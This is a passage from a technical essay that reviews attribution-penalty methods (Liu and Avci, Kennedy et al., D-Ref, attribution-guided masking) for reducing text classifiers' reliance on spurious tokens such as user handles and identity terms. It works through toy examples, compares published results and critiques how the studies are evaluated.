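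Transformers such as BERT and GPT-2 offer many more substitutes. A handle is split into several pieces, and tweets that contain it also share topics and phrasing. Attention also copies information between positions, so by the last layer the vector for "ride" may contain information about the handle. A penalty on the last layer's attention to the handle's position could then fall to zero while that information still reached the prediction through other positions.

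A penalty on the gradient with respect to the handle's input vector would cover all of those routes, but it measures only a slope. Suppose a network turns the spurious cue s, still +1 or −1, into a contribution of tanh(k × s) to the logit, where tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and +1. Raising k from 1 to 4 reduces Gradient×Input from 0.42 to 0.005, yet reversing the cue then moves the logit by 2.0 instead of 1.5. Training could therefore nearly eliminate the penalty by making the function steeper in the middle and flatter at the ends, while the classifier relies on the cue more than before. *Right for Better Reasons* makes a related objection to the method of Ross and colleagues, that input gradients only approximate the decision boundary.

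Occlusion and integrated gradients would both measure the cue's full effect in this example, since they compare the output with and without it. They still cannot prevent the classifier from relying on other words instead.

### Identity terms in Wikipedia comments

Liu and Avci wanted to stop a toxicity classifier from treating identity terms such as "gay" as signs of abuse. They trained a convolutional network, which detects short word sequences, from scratch on 95,692 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, 9.7% of them toxic. Their penalty is λ × Σ (φᵢ − tᵢ)², where tᵢ is the developer's chosen target for the attribution score φᵢ. They set the target to zero for identity terms.

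After plain training, a classifier gave "I am gay" a 0.915 probability of being toxic and "I am straight" 0.085. With the penalty, the probabilities were 0.141 and 0.144. The next table compares the penalty with plain training and with replacing all identity terms by one placeholder. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random toxic text above a random harmless one. The invented sentences come from templates such as "Being [identity] is wonderful" and "I hate [identity]". For the last column, Liu and Avci added up the absolute differences between the false-positive rate on each term's invented sentences and the overall rate.

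| Training | F1, Wikipedia | AUC, Wikipedia | AUC, invented sentences | Unevenness of false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.728 | 0.948 | 0.885 | 2.77 |
| Placeholder | 0.607 | 0.904 | 0.930 | 0.00 |
| Attribution penalty | 0.752 | 0.960 | 0.952 | 0.01 |

The last column shows little more than that the penalty reduced the classifier's reliance on the identity terms. The sentences for different groups are identical apart from the term, so any classifier that ignores the terms must treat the groups alike. It is more impressive that the penalty didn't reduce F1 on real comments. But F1 rose by only 0.024, and on comments that contain an identity term it rose only from 0.692 to 0.697.

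The placeholder result is harder to trust. Accuracy dropped by 2.1 points on comments with an identity term and by 1.6 points over the whole test set. Unless most comments contain such a term, accuracy must also have dropped on comments that the replacement didn't change. Liu and Avci suggest that replacing the terms removed useful information, but that wouldn't explain a drop on unchanged comments, so something else probably went wrong in training.

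The penalty also works on a classifier that has already been trained without it. Liu and Avci trained such a classifier for two more epochs with the penalty. The unevenness of its false positives fell to 0.00 and its AUC on the invented sentences rose to 0.925, but its F1 on Wikipedia fell to 0.720.

A target above zero trains the classifier to rely more on the listed tokens. When Liu and Avci set the target to 1 for a list of swear words and insults, the classifier performed much better with only 1% or 5% of the training data, but at those sizes it was no better than a simple rule that flags any comment containing a listed word.

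### Occlusion scores and group names

In *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) applied the penalty to BERT, using scores that need no second derivatives. The simpler score, occlusion (OC), measures how much the difference between the two labels' logits changes when padding replaces the group name. Each score is a difference between two model outputs, so one ordinary backward pass is enough. An epoch took 12.6 minutes, compared with 5 for plain fine-tuning.

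Their second score, sampling and occlusion (SOC), took 19.6 minutes per epoch. It replaces the words around the group name with samples from a language model, computes the occlusion score for each sample, and averages the results. Suppose a group name adds 2 to the hate logit next to an abusive word and subtracts 2 next to a neutral one. Its occlusion score is then +2 or −2, and the square is 4 either way. If half of the sampled neighbours are abusive and half are neutral, the SOC score is 0 and there is no penalty. The classifier can therefore learn to use a name in combination with certain words, as long as the name alone doesn't push the prediction in one direction.

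The researchers trained on posts from Gab, a social network with a lot of hate speech, and penalised 25 terms chosen from the words that a linear classifier weighted most heavily. To measure false alarms, they collected 12,500 *New York Times* articles containing the terms and assumed that none was hateful, so accuracy on these articles is the share that the classifier doesn't flag. For comparison, they deleted the terms from the training and test texts.

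In *Reproducibility Report*, Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021) repeated most of the experiment with the original code. The table gives both sets of results, in percent. The researchers write the penalty strength λ as α.

| Training | Gab F1, original | News accuracy, original | Gab F1, repeat | News accuracy, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 67.9 | 77.8 | 60.1 | 70.5 |
| Terms deleted | 63.4 | 89.8 | 57.8 | 84.4 |
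| OC penalty, α = 0.1 | 64.1 | 89.4 | 56.5 | 90.2 |
| SOC penalty, α = 0.1 | 69.5 | 83.2 | 64.2 | 74.6 |
| SOC penalty, α = 1.0 | 66.7 | 90.1 | – | – |

In the original experiment, the stronger SOC penalty reduced the false alarm rate on news articles from 22% to 10%. Deletion reduced it about as much, but its F1 on Gab was 3.3 points lower. The OC penalty did no better than deletion. Deletion also lowered recall from 66.8% to 60.1%, whereas the SOC penalties slightly raised it. SOC's advantage over deletion makes sense if group names are necessary for recognising hate speech but not enough on their own, since an attack on a group usually has to name it.

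Kennedy and colleagues say their method improved both measures on Gab, but only the weaker penalty did. It raised F1 by 1.6 points, less than the standard deviation of 3.1 points between runs of plain fine-tuning. The classifier trained with it still flagged 17% of the news articles.

In the repeat, the weaker SOC penalty again improved both measures, though all its scores were lower. The two studies got opposite results with data from Stormfront, a white-supremacist forum. Kennedy and colleagues found that the stronger SOC penalty raised accuracy on news articles from 92.3% to 95.4%, while Purohit and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 91.9% to 90.9%. Purohit and colleagues still list the Stormfront improvements among the claims they reproduced. They also say they lacked the time to run the SOC model often enough for a detailed comparison.

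The penalties did not consistently help on hate speech from another source. When Kennedy and colleagues trained on Gab and tested on Stormfront, every penalty lowered F1, from 42.8 to between 39.2 and 41.9. When they trained on Stormfront and tested on Gab, every penalty raised F1, from 53.8 to between 55.8 and 56.9.

They also ranked all words by their average SOC score before and after training with the penalty. "Muslim" fell by 1,855 places and "jews" by 773. The words that moved up into the top 20 included "infection", "poisoned" and "traitor", which they take as evidence that the classifier had learned more general signs of hate. But "stayed", which rose by 5,606 places, "alive" and "ought" also entered the top 20, and none of these has an obvious connection with hatred, so some of the reliance may have moved to other spurious words.

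### Rebuilding the list from target errors

A fixed list of group names misses every other spurious word. Bose and colleagues therefore designed D-Ref, short for Dynamic Model Refinement, which builds a new list after each epoch from the classifier's mistakes on about 1,000 labelled target texts:

1. **Rank the source tokens.** Average each token's attribution score over the source texts that the classifier labels as hate, leaving out rare words and function words such as "the". Keep the top 500 tokens. Make a second ranking for texts labelled harmless.
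2. **Collect suspects from the errors.** In each harmless target text that the classifier labelled as hate, take the tokens with the highest scores, between 10% and 40% of the text's length.
3. **Filter the suspects.** Drop any token that also has a high score in a correctly recognised hateful text, and any that is not among the top 500 for hate. Do the same for missed hate speech, using the ranking for harmless texts.
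4. **Penalise the rest.** Train for another epoch on the source texts with a penalty on the surviving tokens, then build a new list.

The third step protects some words that the classifier needs, but the lists still mix very different kinds of token. One list of tokens suspected of causing false alarms included "females", "countries" and "americans" as well as "idiots" and "hating". A list of tokens suspected of causing the classifier to miss hate speech included "gorgeous", "journalist" and "hitler".

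The researchers used three collections of posts and tested every ordered pair as source and target, which gives six transfers. They measured macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for hate and non-hate. The table gives the average over the six transfers for three attribution methods. The first multiplies attention weights by their gradients. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a reference input. The fixed list combines the group names from Liu and Avci with those from Kennedy and colleagues.

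| Training | Scaled attention | Integrated gradients | DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list, penalised | 58.8 | 57.6 | 57.6 |
| D-Ref list, tokens masked | 57.8 | 58.2 | 57.8 |
| D-Ref list, penalised | 58.7 | 58.9 | 58.4 |
| Both lists, penalised | 59.0 | 59.0 | 58.8 |

Plain fine-tuning scored 57.3. Penalising D-Ref's tokens added 1.1 to 1.6 points and was slightly better than masking them in the source texts. With scaled attention, however, the fixed list did as well as the rebuilt one. Bose and colleagues also ran Kennedy and colleagues' original method, which uses SOC scores, with two lists. It scored 54.3 and 56.0, both worse than plain fine-tuning. So the choice of attribution method and its settings can matter more than how the list is compiled.

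These gains are small. Classifiers tested on the same collection they were trained on averaged 71.3. Plain fine-tuning averaged 14 points lower when tested on a different collection, and the best D-Ref result with a rebuilt list alone recovered about a ninth of that difference. Scores for single transfers often varied by 2 points or more between runs, but the improvement over plain fine-tuning was still statistically significant in three or four of the six transfers, depending on the attribution method.

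With integrated gradients, the score on the source data fell from 71.3 to 69.4, and the score on the target data rose from 57.3 to 58.9. The generalization gap shrank by 3.5 points, but over half of that came from the drop in the source score. Part of the drop may be due to model selection, because the researchers used source data to choose the plain classifier that scored 71.3 and target data to choose the D-Ref classifiers.

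Labelling a thousand target texts is considerable work, more than a tenth of the labelling needed for the smallest source collection, which has 8,720 training texts. Bose and colleagues used the same labels to tune and select every model in the comparison, so the baselines benefited from them too. But they never tested the obvious alternative of adding the thousand texts to the training data. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether D-Ref is a good use of the labels.

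Unlabelled target texts are easier to get and seem to help more in combination with D-Ref. The researchers first continued BERT's pre-training on target texts by having it predict hidden words. This model scored 58.1 after ordinary fine-tuning and between 59.6 and 60.8 with D-Ref.

These experiments do not test the tokens suspected in the railway tweets, because the researchers removed numbers and infrequent handles from the texts before training. D-Ref could not have listed an unfamiliar handle anyway, because it lists only tokens that appear in the ranking of source tokens.

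### Setting the strength of the penalty

Developers usually choose a setting like λ by trying several values and keeping the one that scores best on held-out source data. That can fail here, because held-out source data contains the same spurious links as the training data. In the two-cue model, this procedure would always choose a λ below 0.044, where the penalty has no effect on the labels. Liu and Avci used this procedure, testing powers of ten and choosing a million. It worked for them because the penalty happened to raise F1 on the source data too.

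Ross and colleagues suggest raising λ until the penalty and the classification loss are about equal in size. In their experiments, setting λ wrong by a factor of ten made little difference, but a much larger λ left the network guessing at random. For the two-cue model, the rule gives λ = 0.25 / 2.20², or about 0.05, at the weights that plain training reaches. That is only just above the threshold, so trying several larger values as well would be safer.

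Some data from outside the source domain is a better guide. A developer could copy the news test without paying for a thousand target labels, by collecting harmless texts that contain the listed words. This set measures only false alarms, so a classifier that never flags anything would get a perfect score. The developer also has to check recall on hateful texts, preferably including some in which a listed word matters.

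### Choosing which words to list

A longer list leaves the classifier fewer substitutes to rely on. The effect of a penalty can also spread to related words. In one example from Bose and colleagues, penalising "dark" and "africans" also reduced the attribution on "blacks", which was not on the list. This spread isn't reliable, since fine-tuning moved "movie" but not "film" in experiments by Chew and colleagues. However, combining D-Ref's lists with the fixed one added at most 0.4 points, so wider coverage may help little.

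A longer list is also more likely to include words that the classifier needs, such as the number in "3 hours late". Liu and Avci acknowledge that their penalty makes the classifier ignore an identity term even when the term itself is the insult.

This kind of harm can go undetected on source data. If a developer lists the wrong feature in the two-cue model and fully suppresses the genuine cue, source accuracy stays at 0.90 and target accuracy stays at 0.50. But the classifier no longer uses opinions at all, and its target loss rises from 0.88 to 1.20.

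For a token that is irrelevant in nearly every text, such as a handle, replacing it with a placeholder takes less work than a penalty and is more reliable. If the developer makes the same replacement in training and in use, the classifier can't tell one company's handle from another's, even if the handles never occurred in training. A penalty makes more sense for words such as group names, which a classifier has to read in context but should not treat as evidence on their own.

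## Training without a list: attribution-guided masking

Attribution-guided masking (AGM), which Harkare and colleagues published in May 2026, replaces the word list with a rule that selects tokens separately in each text. During fine-tuning, it scores every token, selects roughly the quarter with the largest scores, and penalises those scores. It needs no target texts or human judgments about words.

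### The penalty step by step

For each training text, AGM works as follows:

1. Run the text through RoBERTa. The last layer produces a vector hᵢ for every token position i, and the classifier pools these vectors into one to predict the label.
2. Compute the classification loss and its gradient with respect to each hᵢ.
3. Compute each position's Gradient×Input score, using the last layer's vectors instead of the input vectors:

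aᵢ = Σⱼ (∂loss/∂hᵢⱼ) × hᵢⱼ

4. Flag every position whose score, ignoring its sign, is above the 75th percentile for that text.
5. Average the squared scores over the set M of flagged positions:

L_mask = (1/|M|) × Σ aᵢ², with i running over M

6. Train on the combined loss, −ln p(correct label) + λ₁ × L_mask, with λ₁ = 0.1.

The railway tweet "@northrail ngl loved the 40 minute ride" shows what the rule selects. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose each position's last-layer vector adds to the logit the amount in the original railway table. The probability p of the correct label, positive, is then 0.35, and each token's score is its contribution times −(1 − p) = −0.65.

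| Token | Contribution to the logit | Score aᵢ | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| @northrail | −1.2 | +0.77 | Yes |
| ngl | −0.5 | +0.32 | No |
| loved | +2.0 | −1.29 | Yes |
| 40 | −0.9 | +0.58 | No |
| the, minute, ride | 0 | 0 | No |

The 75th percentile of the seven absolute scores is 0.68, so the rule flags the handle and "loved". L_mask is (0.77² + 1.29²)/2, or 1.13, which adds 0.11 to the loss. About three quarters of that comes from "loved", the only word in the tweet that expresses an opinion. The number and the slang both push towards the wrong label, but the rule doesn't penalize them.

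A positive score means the token raises the loss, so the signs separate "loved" from the three tokens that mislead the classifier. AGM discards the signs. A rule that kept them could leave "loved" unmasked here, but it would not help with complaints, where the handle pushes the classifier towards the correct label.

### The optional counterfactual text

The full version of AGM adds another step. It replaces the flagged tokens with [MASK] and has a language model fill the gaps. It keeps the new text only if the classifier gives it the same label as the original. It then adds a contrastive loss, the squared distance between the vectors z and z′ that represent the two texts:

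L_CCL = ‖z − z′‖²

This term also has a weight of 0.1. Minimising the term makes the classifier represent the two texts similarly, which makes sense if the flagged tokens are irrelevant.

In the railway tweet they are not. The masked version is "[MASK] ngl [MASK] the 40 minute ride", and the language model could easily fill it in as "I ngl hated the 40 minute ride". The classifier mistakenly labelled the original negative and would presumably label the new text negative too. The new text would then pass the check, and training would pull the representations of "loved" and "hated" together. The check compares only the classifier's two predictions, so it cannot detect a change in the correct label.

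The language model that fills the gaps shares its main layers with the classifier, which Harkare and colleagues see as a useful feedback loop. However, the replacements may get worse as fine-tuning changes those layers, because no term in the training loss rewards good word predictions.

The contrastive loss made little difference, so they recommend leaving it out and call the simpler version mask-only. Mask-only still needs a second backward pass to differentiate the scores. They put AGM's training time at two to three times that of standard fine-tuning, counting both the extra backward pass and the counterfactual text.

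### What the flagging rule selects

The rule has no test for whether a cue is spurious, so in the two-cue model it flags whichever cue has the larger weight. The table gives the weights that minimise the average loss with AGM's penalty. The spurious cue is again the more reliable cue in the source domain and random in the target domain.

| λ₁ | Weight of genuine cue | Weight of spurious cue | Target accuracy |
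|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 | 2.20 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 1.22 | 1.83 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.65 |

A penalty on the spurious cue alone raised target accuracy to 0.80 at λ = 0.1. AGM cannot reach that accuracy at any penalty strength. Once the two cues have equal weights, lowering the spurious weight further would make the genuine cue the stronger one, and the penalty would switch to it. With equal weights, the classifier's predictions are no better than chance whenever the cues disagree.

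AGM lowers target accuracy if the genuine cue is already the stronger one. When the genuine cue is right 95% of the time, plain training gives a target accuracy of 0.95 because the classifier always follows that cue. A strong enough AGM penalty makes the weights equal, and target accuracy drops to about 0.73.

AGM is more likely to work on real texts because they have more than two tokens. The penalty lowers the highest scores, which encourages the classifier to rely on more tokens. That would help with a film review in which a single "4/10" outweighs a page of praise, but it would be less useful for a short tweet with one opinion word. The benefit also depends on whether the classifier's strongest tokens are spurious, and in the film reviews that Wang and colleagues examined, nearly all of them were genuine.

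Other methods without word lists do have a criterion for what to select or how to treat it. *ReMask* (2023) trains a classifier to recognise the domain of a text and masks the tokens that reveal it. That would probably mask the handle and spare "loved", but it would also mask informal opinion words such as "mid". *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) looks for a correlated factor inside the model instead of in the tokens, and alters the training updates so that the model doesn't learn to rely on it.

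Like AGM, *MASKER* (Moon, Mo and colleagues, 2020) aims to stop classifiers from relying too much on a few keywords. It selects the words that receive the most attention across the whole dataset as keywords and applies two penalties. The first hides keywords and requires the model to reconstruct them from the rest of the text. The second hides many of the other words and penalises confident predictions on what is left. This suits keywords that are necessary but not sufficient for a prediction, because the classifier can still use them as long as it also uses the context.

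Moon and colleagues also tested whether it matters which words the method selects. They trained BERT on a quarter of the categories in a set of Amazon reviews and measured how well it could distinguish reviews in those categories from reviews in the others. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, plain BERT scored 80.6. Training it to reconstruct random words gave 80.5, while training it to reconstruct the words with the most attention gave 83.3. So a model's own attention scores can identify useful words to train on, at least when the training doesn't assume those words are irrelevant. With both penalties, accuracy was 10.9 points lower on film reviews than on food reviews, compared with 19.2 points lower without them.

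### How confidence affects the penalty

AGM computes its scores from the loss, so each score contains the factor (1 − p), the classifier's error on that text. If the error falls from 0.4 to 0.01 while a token's contribution to the logit stays the same, the token's score shrinks by a factor of 40 and its square by a factor of 1,600.

In practice, a token's contribution to the logit usually grows as the classifier becomes confident. When the error falls from 0.4 to 0.01, the logit rises from 0.41 to 4.6, or about 11 times. If the token's contribution grows in the same proportion, the squared score becomes only about 12 times smaller, but the penalty still falls while the token contributes 11 times as much to the logit.

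This creates an incentive to rely on the token more. Suppose that a token is the only evidence in a text and contributes c to the logit of the correct label. The size of its score is

|a| = c / (1 + eᶜ)

The squared score rises until c is about 1.28 and then falls. Raising c from 2 to 4 makes it 11 times smaller. A classifier that already relies heavily on the token can therefore lower the penalty by relying on it even more.

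In the two-cue model, the classifier can't exploit this because the spurious cue leads it to the wrong label in a fixed share of the texts, and higher confidence would increase the loss on those texts. This limit doesn't apply to a large network that learns to classify nearly all its training texts correctly.

Using the loss also has an advantage, because the penalty then falls mostly on texts the classifier mislabels. Without the penalty, the two-cue classifier mislabels 10% of the source texts, and those texts would account for about three quarters of AGM's penalty. In the railway tweet, the penalty mainly pushes the handle's contribution towards zero. It hardly affects "loved", because shrinking that word's contribution would lower the penalty directly but also make the correct label less probable, which would raise the penalty by almost the same amount. The penalty keeps this focus on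 errors only while the classifier still mislabels some of its training texts.

Taking the gradient of the logit would remove the factor (1 − p). Research on a related problem, identifying which training documents influenced a language model's output, suggests that this can matter in practice. In one test in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), scores based on the ten most important tokens found 30% of the relevant documents with cross-entropy gradients and all of them with gradients of the log-odds. The researchers attribute the difference to cross-entropy gradients suppressing the signal. Harkare and colleagues do not report a logit-based version of AGM.

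### What the last layer's scores measure

The scores depend on how the classifier pools the last layer's vectors. Hugging Face's standard RoBERTa classifier, which Harkare and colleagues used, uses only the vector at the first position, a special token that stands for the whole text. If AGM uses that classifier unchanged, the last-layer gradient is zero at every other position, so every word scores zero. The rule then flags only the first position, and the penalty acts on the prediction as a whole rather than on any particular word.

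The paper does not say how the classifier pools the vectors, and it provides no link to the code. It mentions the first position's vector only as the z in the contrastive loss. Its heatmaps show different scores on different words, which would be impossible if the classifier used only the first position's vector. The classifier more likely averages the vectors of all positions.

Averaging would cause another problem, because each position's gradient is divided by the number of positions. Suppose a 200-token review has 50 flagged tokens that contribute 0.06 each, for a logit of 3. The error is 0.047, each score is about 0.003, and the penalty adds less than 0.000001 to a classification loss of 0.049. Even if the error were 0.73, the penalty would add only 0.0002. The penalty matters much more in a seven-word tweet, but AGM trains only on reviews when tweets are the target domain. λ₁ = 0.1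 may therefore have been far too small, though this estimate doesn't show that the penalty had no effect, since much larger positive and negative contributions that cancel out would make it stronger.

With either kind of pooling, a last-layer position mixes information from several words. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, estimated how much each input token contributes to each position's vector in BERT. After the last layer, a position's own token contributed a median of 10.7%, and in about 30% of cases some other token contributed more. A high score at the handle's position could therefore partly reflect "loved".

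Gradient×Input was also among the less accurate methods in the planted-token tests on BERT, although those tests used input vectors. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* argues more generally that unreliable attribution scores are a poor signal to optimise. In *From Attribution to Action*, Hong, Chen and colleagues present evidence, mostly from image recognition, that poor guidance about what a model should attend to can make it perform worse.

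### The experiment

Harkare and colleagues tested AGM on four kinds of text: IMDb film reviews, Amazon product reviews, hotel reviews, and tweets from Sentiment140. Each domain had 10,000 training, 2,000 validation and 3,000 test texts, half of them positive. They held out one domain at a time, trained on the other three together, and tested on the held-out domain. They repeated every run with eight random seeds.

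The experiments compared AGM with domain-adversarial training (DANN), invariant risk minimisation (IRM), distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) and gradient matching (Fish), which all try to make a classifier work equally well across domains without scoring individual tokens. All of these used RoBERTa. AGM processed 16 texts per training step and the others 32, which could slightly affect the results.

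The tweets were by far the hardest target. The table also includes two models with plain fine-tuning on the Amazon reviews alone.

| Training | Source F1 | Target F1 on tweets | Generalization gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DANN | 0.952 | 0.688 | 0.264 |
| DRO | 0.951 | 0.703 | 0.248 |
| Fish | 0.954 | 0.707 | 0.247 |
| AGM, full version | 0.950 | 0.706 | 0.244 |
| IRM | 0.945 | 0.706 | 0.238 |
| Plain RoBERTa, Amazon only | 0.954 | 0.710 | 0.244 |
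| Plain BERT, Amazon only | 0.938 | 0.720 | 0.218 |

The mask-only version had the same gap as the full one, 0.244. Harkare and colleagues describe AGM as competitive and acknowledge that the differences among IRM, DRO, Fish and AGM are within the margin of error. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 0.235 to 0.256 for AGM and from 0.218 to 0.266 for IRM. Harkare and colleagues also note that they tested only English texts with two labels.

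### The gap as a measure

The generalization gap is a poor measure for ranking these methods because a classifier can have a smaller gap without scoring better on either the source or the target. AGM's F1 was slightly lower than Fish's on both, but its gap was smaller because it trailed Fish by more on the source than on the target.

When Amazon was the target, every method scored higher on the target than on the source, because the source texts included the difficult tweets. The gap is an absolute difference, so raising the target score further above the source score makes the gap look worse. AGM had the smallest gap of the five methods, 0.021 for the full version, and the lowest target F1, 0.935.

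A large gap can also arise because the target domain is harder. *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (Calderon, Porat and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that scores 90 in its own domain and 75 in each of two others. If a model trained on the first of those domains would score only 80 there, the domain's difficulty accounts for 10 of the 15 points lost. If a model trained on the second would score 70 there, the original model has transferred well, since it scores 5 points higher than a model trained on that domain.

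They therefore split the drop into two parts:

source score − target score = (source score − in-domain target score) + (in-domain target score − target score)

The in-domain target score is the score of a model trained and tested on the target domain. The first part is the difference in difficulty, and the second, called the target drop, is the loss from training on a domain other than the target.

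RoBERTa trained on tweets had an F1 of 0.856 on other tweets. AGM's gap of 0.244 therefore splits into 0.094 for the harder target and 0.150 for the target drop. The tweets may be harder partly because Sentiment140 uses automatic labels. Spurious tokens may not account for all of the remaining 0.150.

The same calculation for Amazon puts AGM 0.019 below a RoBERTa model trained on Amazon reviews, which scored 0.954. The gap doesn't show this weakness because AGM scored 0.021 higher on Amazon than on its source texts.

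Calderon and colleagues measured more than 14,000 domain shifts across seven language tasks. In most tasks, differences in difficulty explained over 70% of the variation in source drops among fine-tuned models, but in sentiment classification they explained only 34%. The ordinary gap is therefore less misleading for sentiment than for most tasks, though it still has to be read alongside an in-domain score.

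### Target scores and the missing comparison

Target F1 matters most to someone choosing a method for a new domain. The table gives it for the full version of AGM on all four domains. The last column shows the best result from plain fine-tuning on a single source domain.

| Target | DANN | IRM | DRO | Fish | AGM | Plain RoBERTa, best single source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 0.903 | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.906 | 0.903 | 0.909 (Amazon) |
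| Amazon | 0.941 | 0.936 | 0.944 | 0.944 | 0.935 | 0.938 (IMDb) |
| Hotels | 0.893 | 0.909 | 0.895 | 0.892 | 0.881 | 0.905 (Amazon) |
| Tweets | 0.688 | 0.706 | 0.703 | 0.707 | 0.706 | 0.710 (Amazon) |

Averaged over the four targets, Fish scored 0.862, DRO 0.860, IRM 0.858, and DANN and AGM 0.856 each. On every target, at least one plain RoBERTa model trained on a single domain did better than AGM trained on three. Some of the differences are tiny, and the comparison favors the single-domain models because the last column shows the best source for each target, chosen after the fact. But RoBERTa trained only on the Amazon reviews beat AGM on all three other domains.

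The paper's main table gives the opposite impression, with a gap of 0.100 for plain RoBERTa on IMDb and 0.017 for AGM. The 0.100 is an average over three models, each trained on one domain. The model trained on hotel reviews had a gap of 0.218, while the other two had gaps of 0.045 and 0.037. The AGM model was trained on three domains at once, with three times as many texts, so the two figures come from different training data as well as different methods.

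Separating the two would require a comparison with plain fine-tuning on the same three domains together, which is missing. There is reason to think plain fine-tuning would have done well. *EMGBench* (2024) found that IRM performed about as well as training with ordinary cross-entropy loss and cites two earlier benchmarks with similar results. In *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026), ordinary training reached an average accuracy of 78.6%, compared with 79.1% for IRM, 78.6% for Fish, 77.9% for group DRO and 75.2% for DANN. Neither comparison used text, so we can't infer from them how plain fine-tuning would do on tweets, but they show why we can't assume that a method that matches IRM or Fish beats plain fine-tuning.

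### Does it matter which tokens AGM penalises?

Harkare and colleagues tested the flagging rule with two more variants, both of which selected tokens at random. One kept the full objective, and the other dropped the penalty and kept only the contrastive loss. The table gives the mean gap and standard deviation over eight seeds.

| Target | Full AGM | Mask-only | Random tokens | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
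| IMDb | 0.017 ± 0.006 | 0.013 ± 0.001 | 0.016 ± 0.005 | 0.017 ± 0.004 |
| Amazon | 0.021 ± 0.007 | 0.019 ± 0.004 | 0.018 ± 0.004 | 0.022 ± 0.004 |
| Hotels | 0.031 ± 0.009 | 0.032 ± 0.010 | 0.033 ± 0.009 | 0.032 ± 0.009 |
| Tweets | 0.244 ± 0.015 | 0.244 ± 0.023 | 0.261 ± 0.020 | 0.260 ± 0.028 |

They conclude that the choice of tokens is the critical component. On the three review domains, the variants are nearly indistinguishable, so the conclusion rests on the tweets. Welch's t-test, which compares two means while allowing for unequal variances, can be applied to the published figures:

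t = (difference between the means) / √(s₁²/8 + s₂²/8)

The t statistic is 0.017/0.0088, or about 1.9, for random tokens against full AGM, and 0.016/0.0112, or about 1.4, for no penalty against full AGM. With this many runs, t would have to be about 2.2 to be significant at the usual 5% level. A test that pairs the runs by seed might be more sensitive, but the paper doesn't report results for individual runs.

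Even a significant difference would not show whether random selection did worse because it chose the wrong tokens or because its penalty was too weak. A random quarter of the tokens has lower scores than the top quarter, so the penalty is weaker. In the railway tweet, two random tokens would give an average L_mask of 0.39, about a third of the 1.13 from the flagged pair. Testing which explanation is right would require raising λ₁ for the random tokens until the two penalties were equally strong.

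### The attribution-drift score

Before developing AGM, Harkare and colleagues tried to predict which transfers between domains would fail. They computed the average integrated-gradients score of each token on the source texts and on the target texts, and measured how different the two lists of averages were:

ADS(S, T) = 1 − cos(average scores on S, average scores on T)

This attribution drift score is 0 if the two lists are proportional and 1 if they have nothing in common. For example, suppose "great", "spielberg" and "@northrail" average 0.5, 0.4 and 0 on film reviews and 0.5, 0 and 0.4 on tweets. The cosine is 0.25/0.41, or 0.61, so the drift is 0.39.

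Across 12 pairs of domains, the drift did not predict the gap. The correlation was 0.21 with a separate model for each domain, 0.007 with one source model applied to both domains, and 0.04 with one source model and only the tokens that occur in both domains. The drift scores in the second version were all between 0.72 and 0.96, which left little variation to correlate with the gap. Harkare and colleagues suggest that the third version failed because the shared tokens are mostly general sentiment words. In the example, restricting the list to "great" would reduce the drift to 0 and discard both tokens that might cause problems.

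The result shows that this score is not a useful predictor, but 12 pairs are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. A correlation of 0.21 from 12 independent pairs has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.41 to 0.70, and these pairs aren't fully independent because they share domains. If attribution scores can't predict which classifiers will fail on new text, that is a reason to doubt AGM, which is built on similar scores, although a penalty could still help even if the scores don't predict failure.

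*Reasoning Stabilization Point* (2026) instead uses drift to find when the evidence a classifier relies on stabilizes during training. It compares the classifier's attribution scores on a fixed set of texts from one epoch to the next. Using the same texts avoids the problem of differing vocabularies, but the comparison provides no information about a new domain.

### Heatmaps, stability and interpretability

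Harkare and colleagues also publish heatmaps that colour each token of a few tweets by its score. Plain RoBERTa's highest scores are on handles, numbers and slang. The scores are much more even with mask-only AGM. In one example, plain RoBERTa wrongly labels a positive tweet as negative and AGM labels it correctly. Harkare and colleagues take these results as confirmation that AGM shifts the classifier's reliance from domain-specific tokens to words that express sentiment.

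The heatmaps are weaker evidence than that. AGM trains the model to lower its highest scores, so flatter heatmaps show only that the penalty worked as intended. The tanh example also showed that a token's score can shrink while the model's reliance on it grows. If the heatmap scores are computed from the loss, as they are in AGM's training, classifying a tweet correctly would also shrink all of its scores. Nor do flatter scores show that the model shifted towards sentiment words, since the penalty applies to those words too.

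The models compared may also differ in more than their use of AGM. The only plain RoBERTa models the paper describes were each trained on one domain, so the AGM model was probably trained on three times as much text. Because the tweets were held out, its training data would also have contained few handles, if any, so training could have changed its response to them only indirectly. A better test would replace the handles in all 3,000 test tweets and count how many of each model's predictions change.

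The case for AGM therefore rests mainly on two practical advantages that its designers emphasise, the first of which is stability. On the tweets, the standard deviation of the gap was 0.015 for full AGM, 0.021 for Fish and 0.036 for IRM. IRM also failed completely with its first settings and had to be retuned. But the designers recommend the mask-only version of AGM, which had a standard deviation of 0.023, slightly higher than that of Fish. To get the stability of full AGM, a developer would have to keep the contrastive loss, with its extra computation and doubtful replacement texts.

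The other advantage is interpretability, because AGM shows which tokens it penalises in each text. A developer could notice that "loved" is among them and stop the training. But developers can also compute Gradient×Input scores, which AGM uses, on a model trained with Fish or by plain fine-tuning, and can use a more accurate attribution method if one is available.

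## Training-time alternatives that do not penalise attribution

Developers can also reduce a classifier's reliance on spurious tokens without computing attribution scores. The methods they can use depend on what they have besides the labelled texts, such as edited copies of the texts or a record of each text's domain or group.

### With nothing but the texts

The easiest remedy is token normalisation. A few lines of code replace every user handle with one placeholder, every link with another and every number with a third, in both training and use. The railway tweet then reads "USER ngl loved the NUMBER minute ride".

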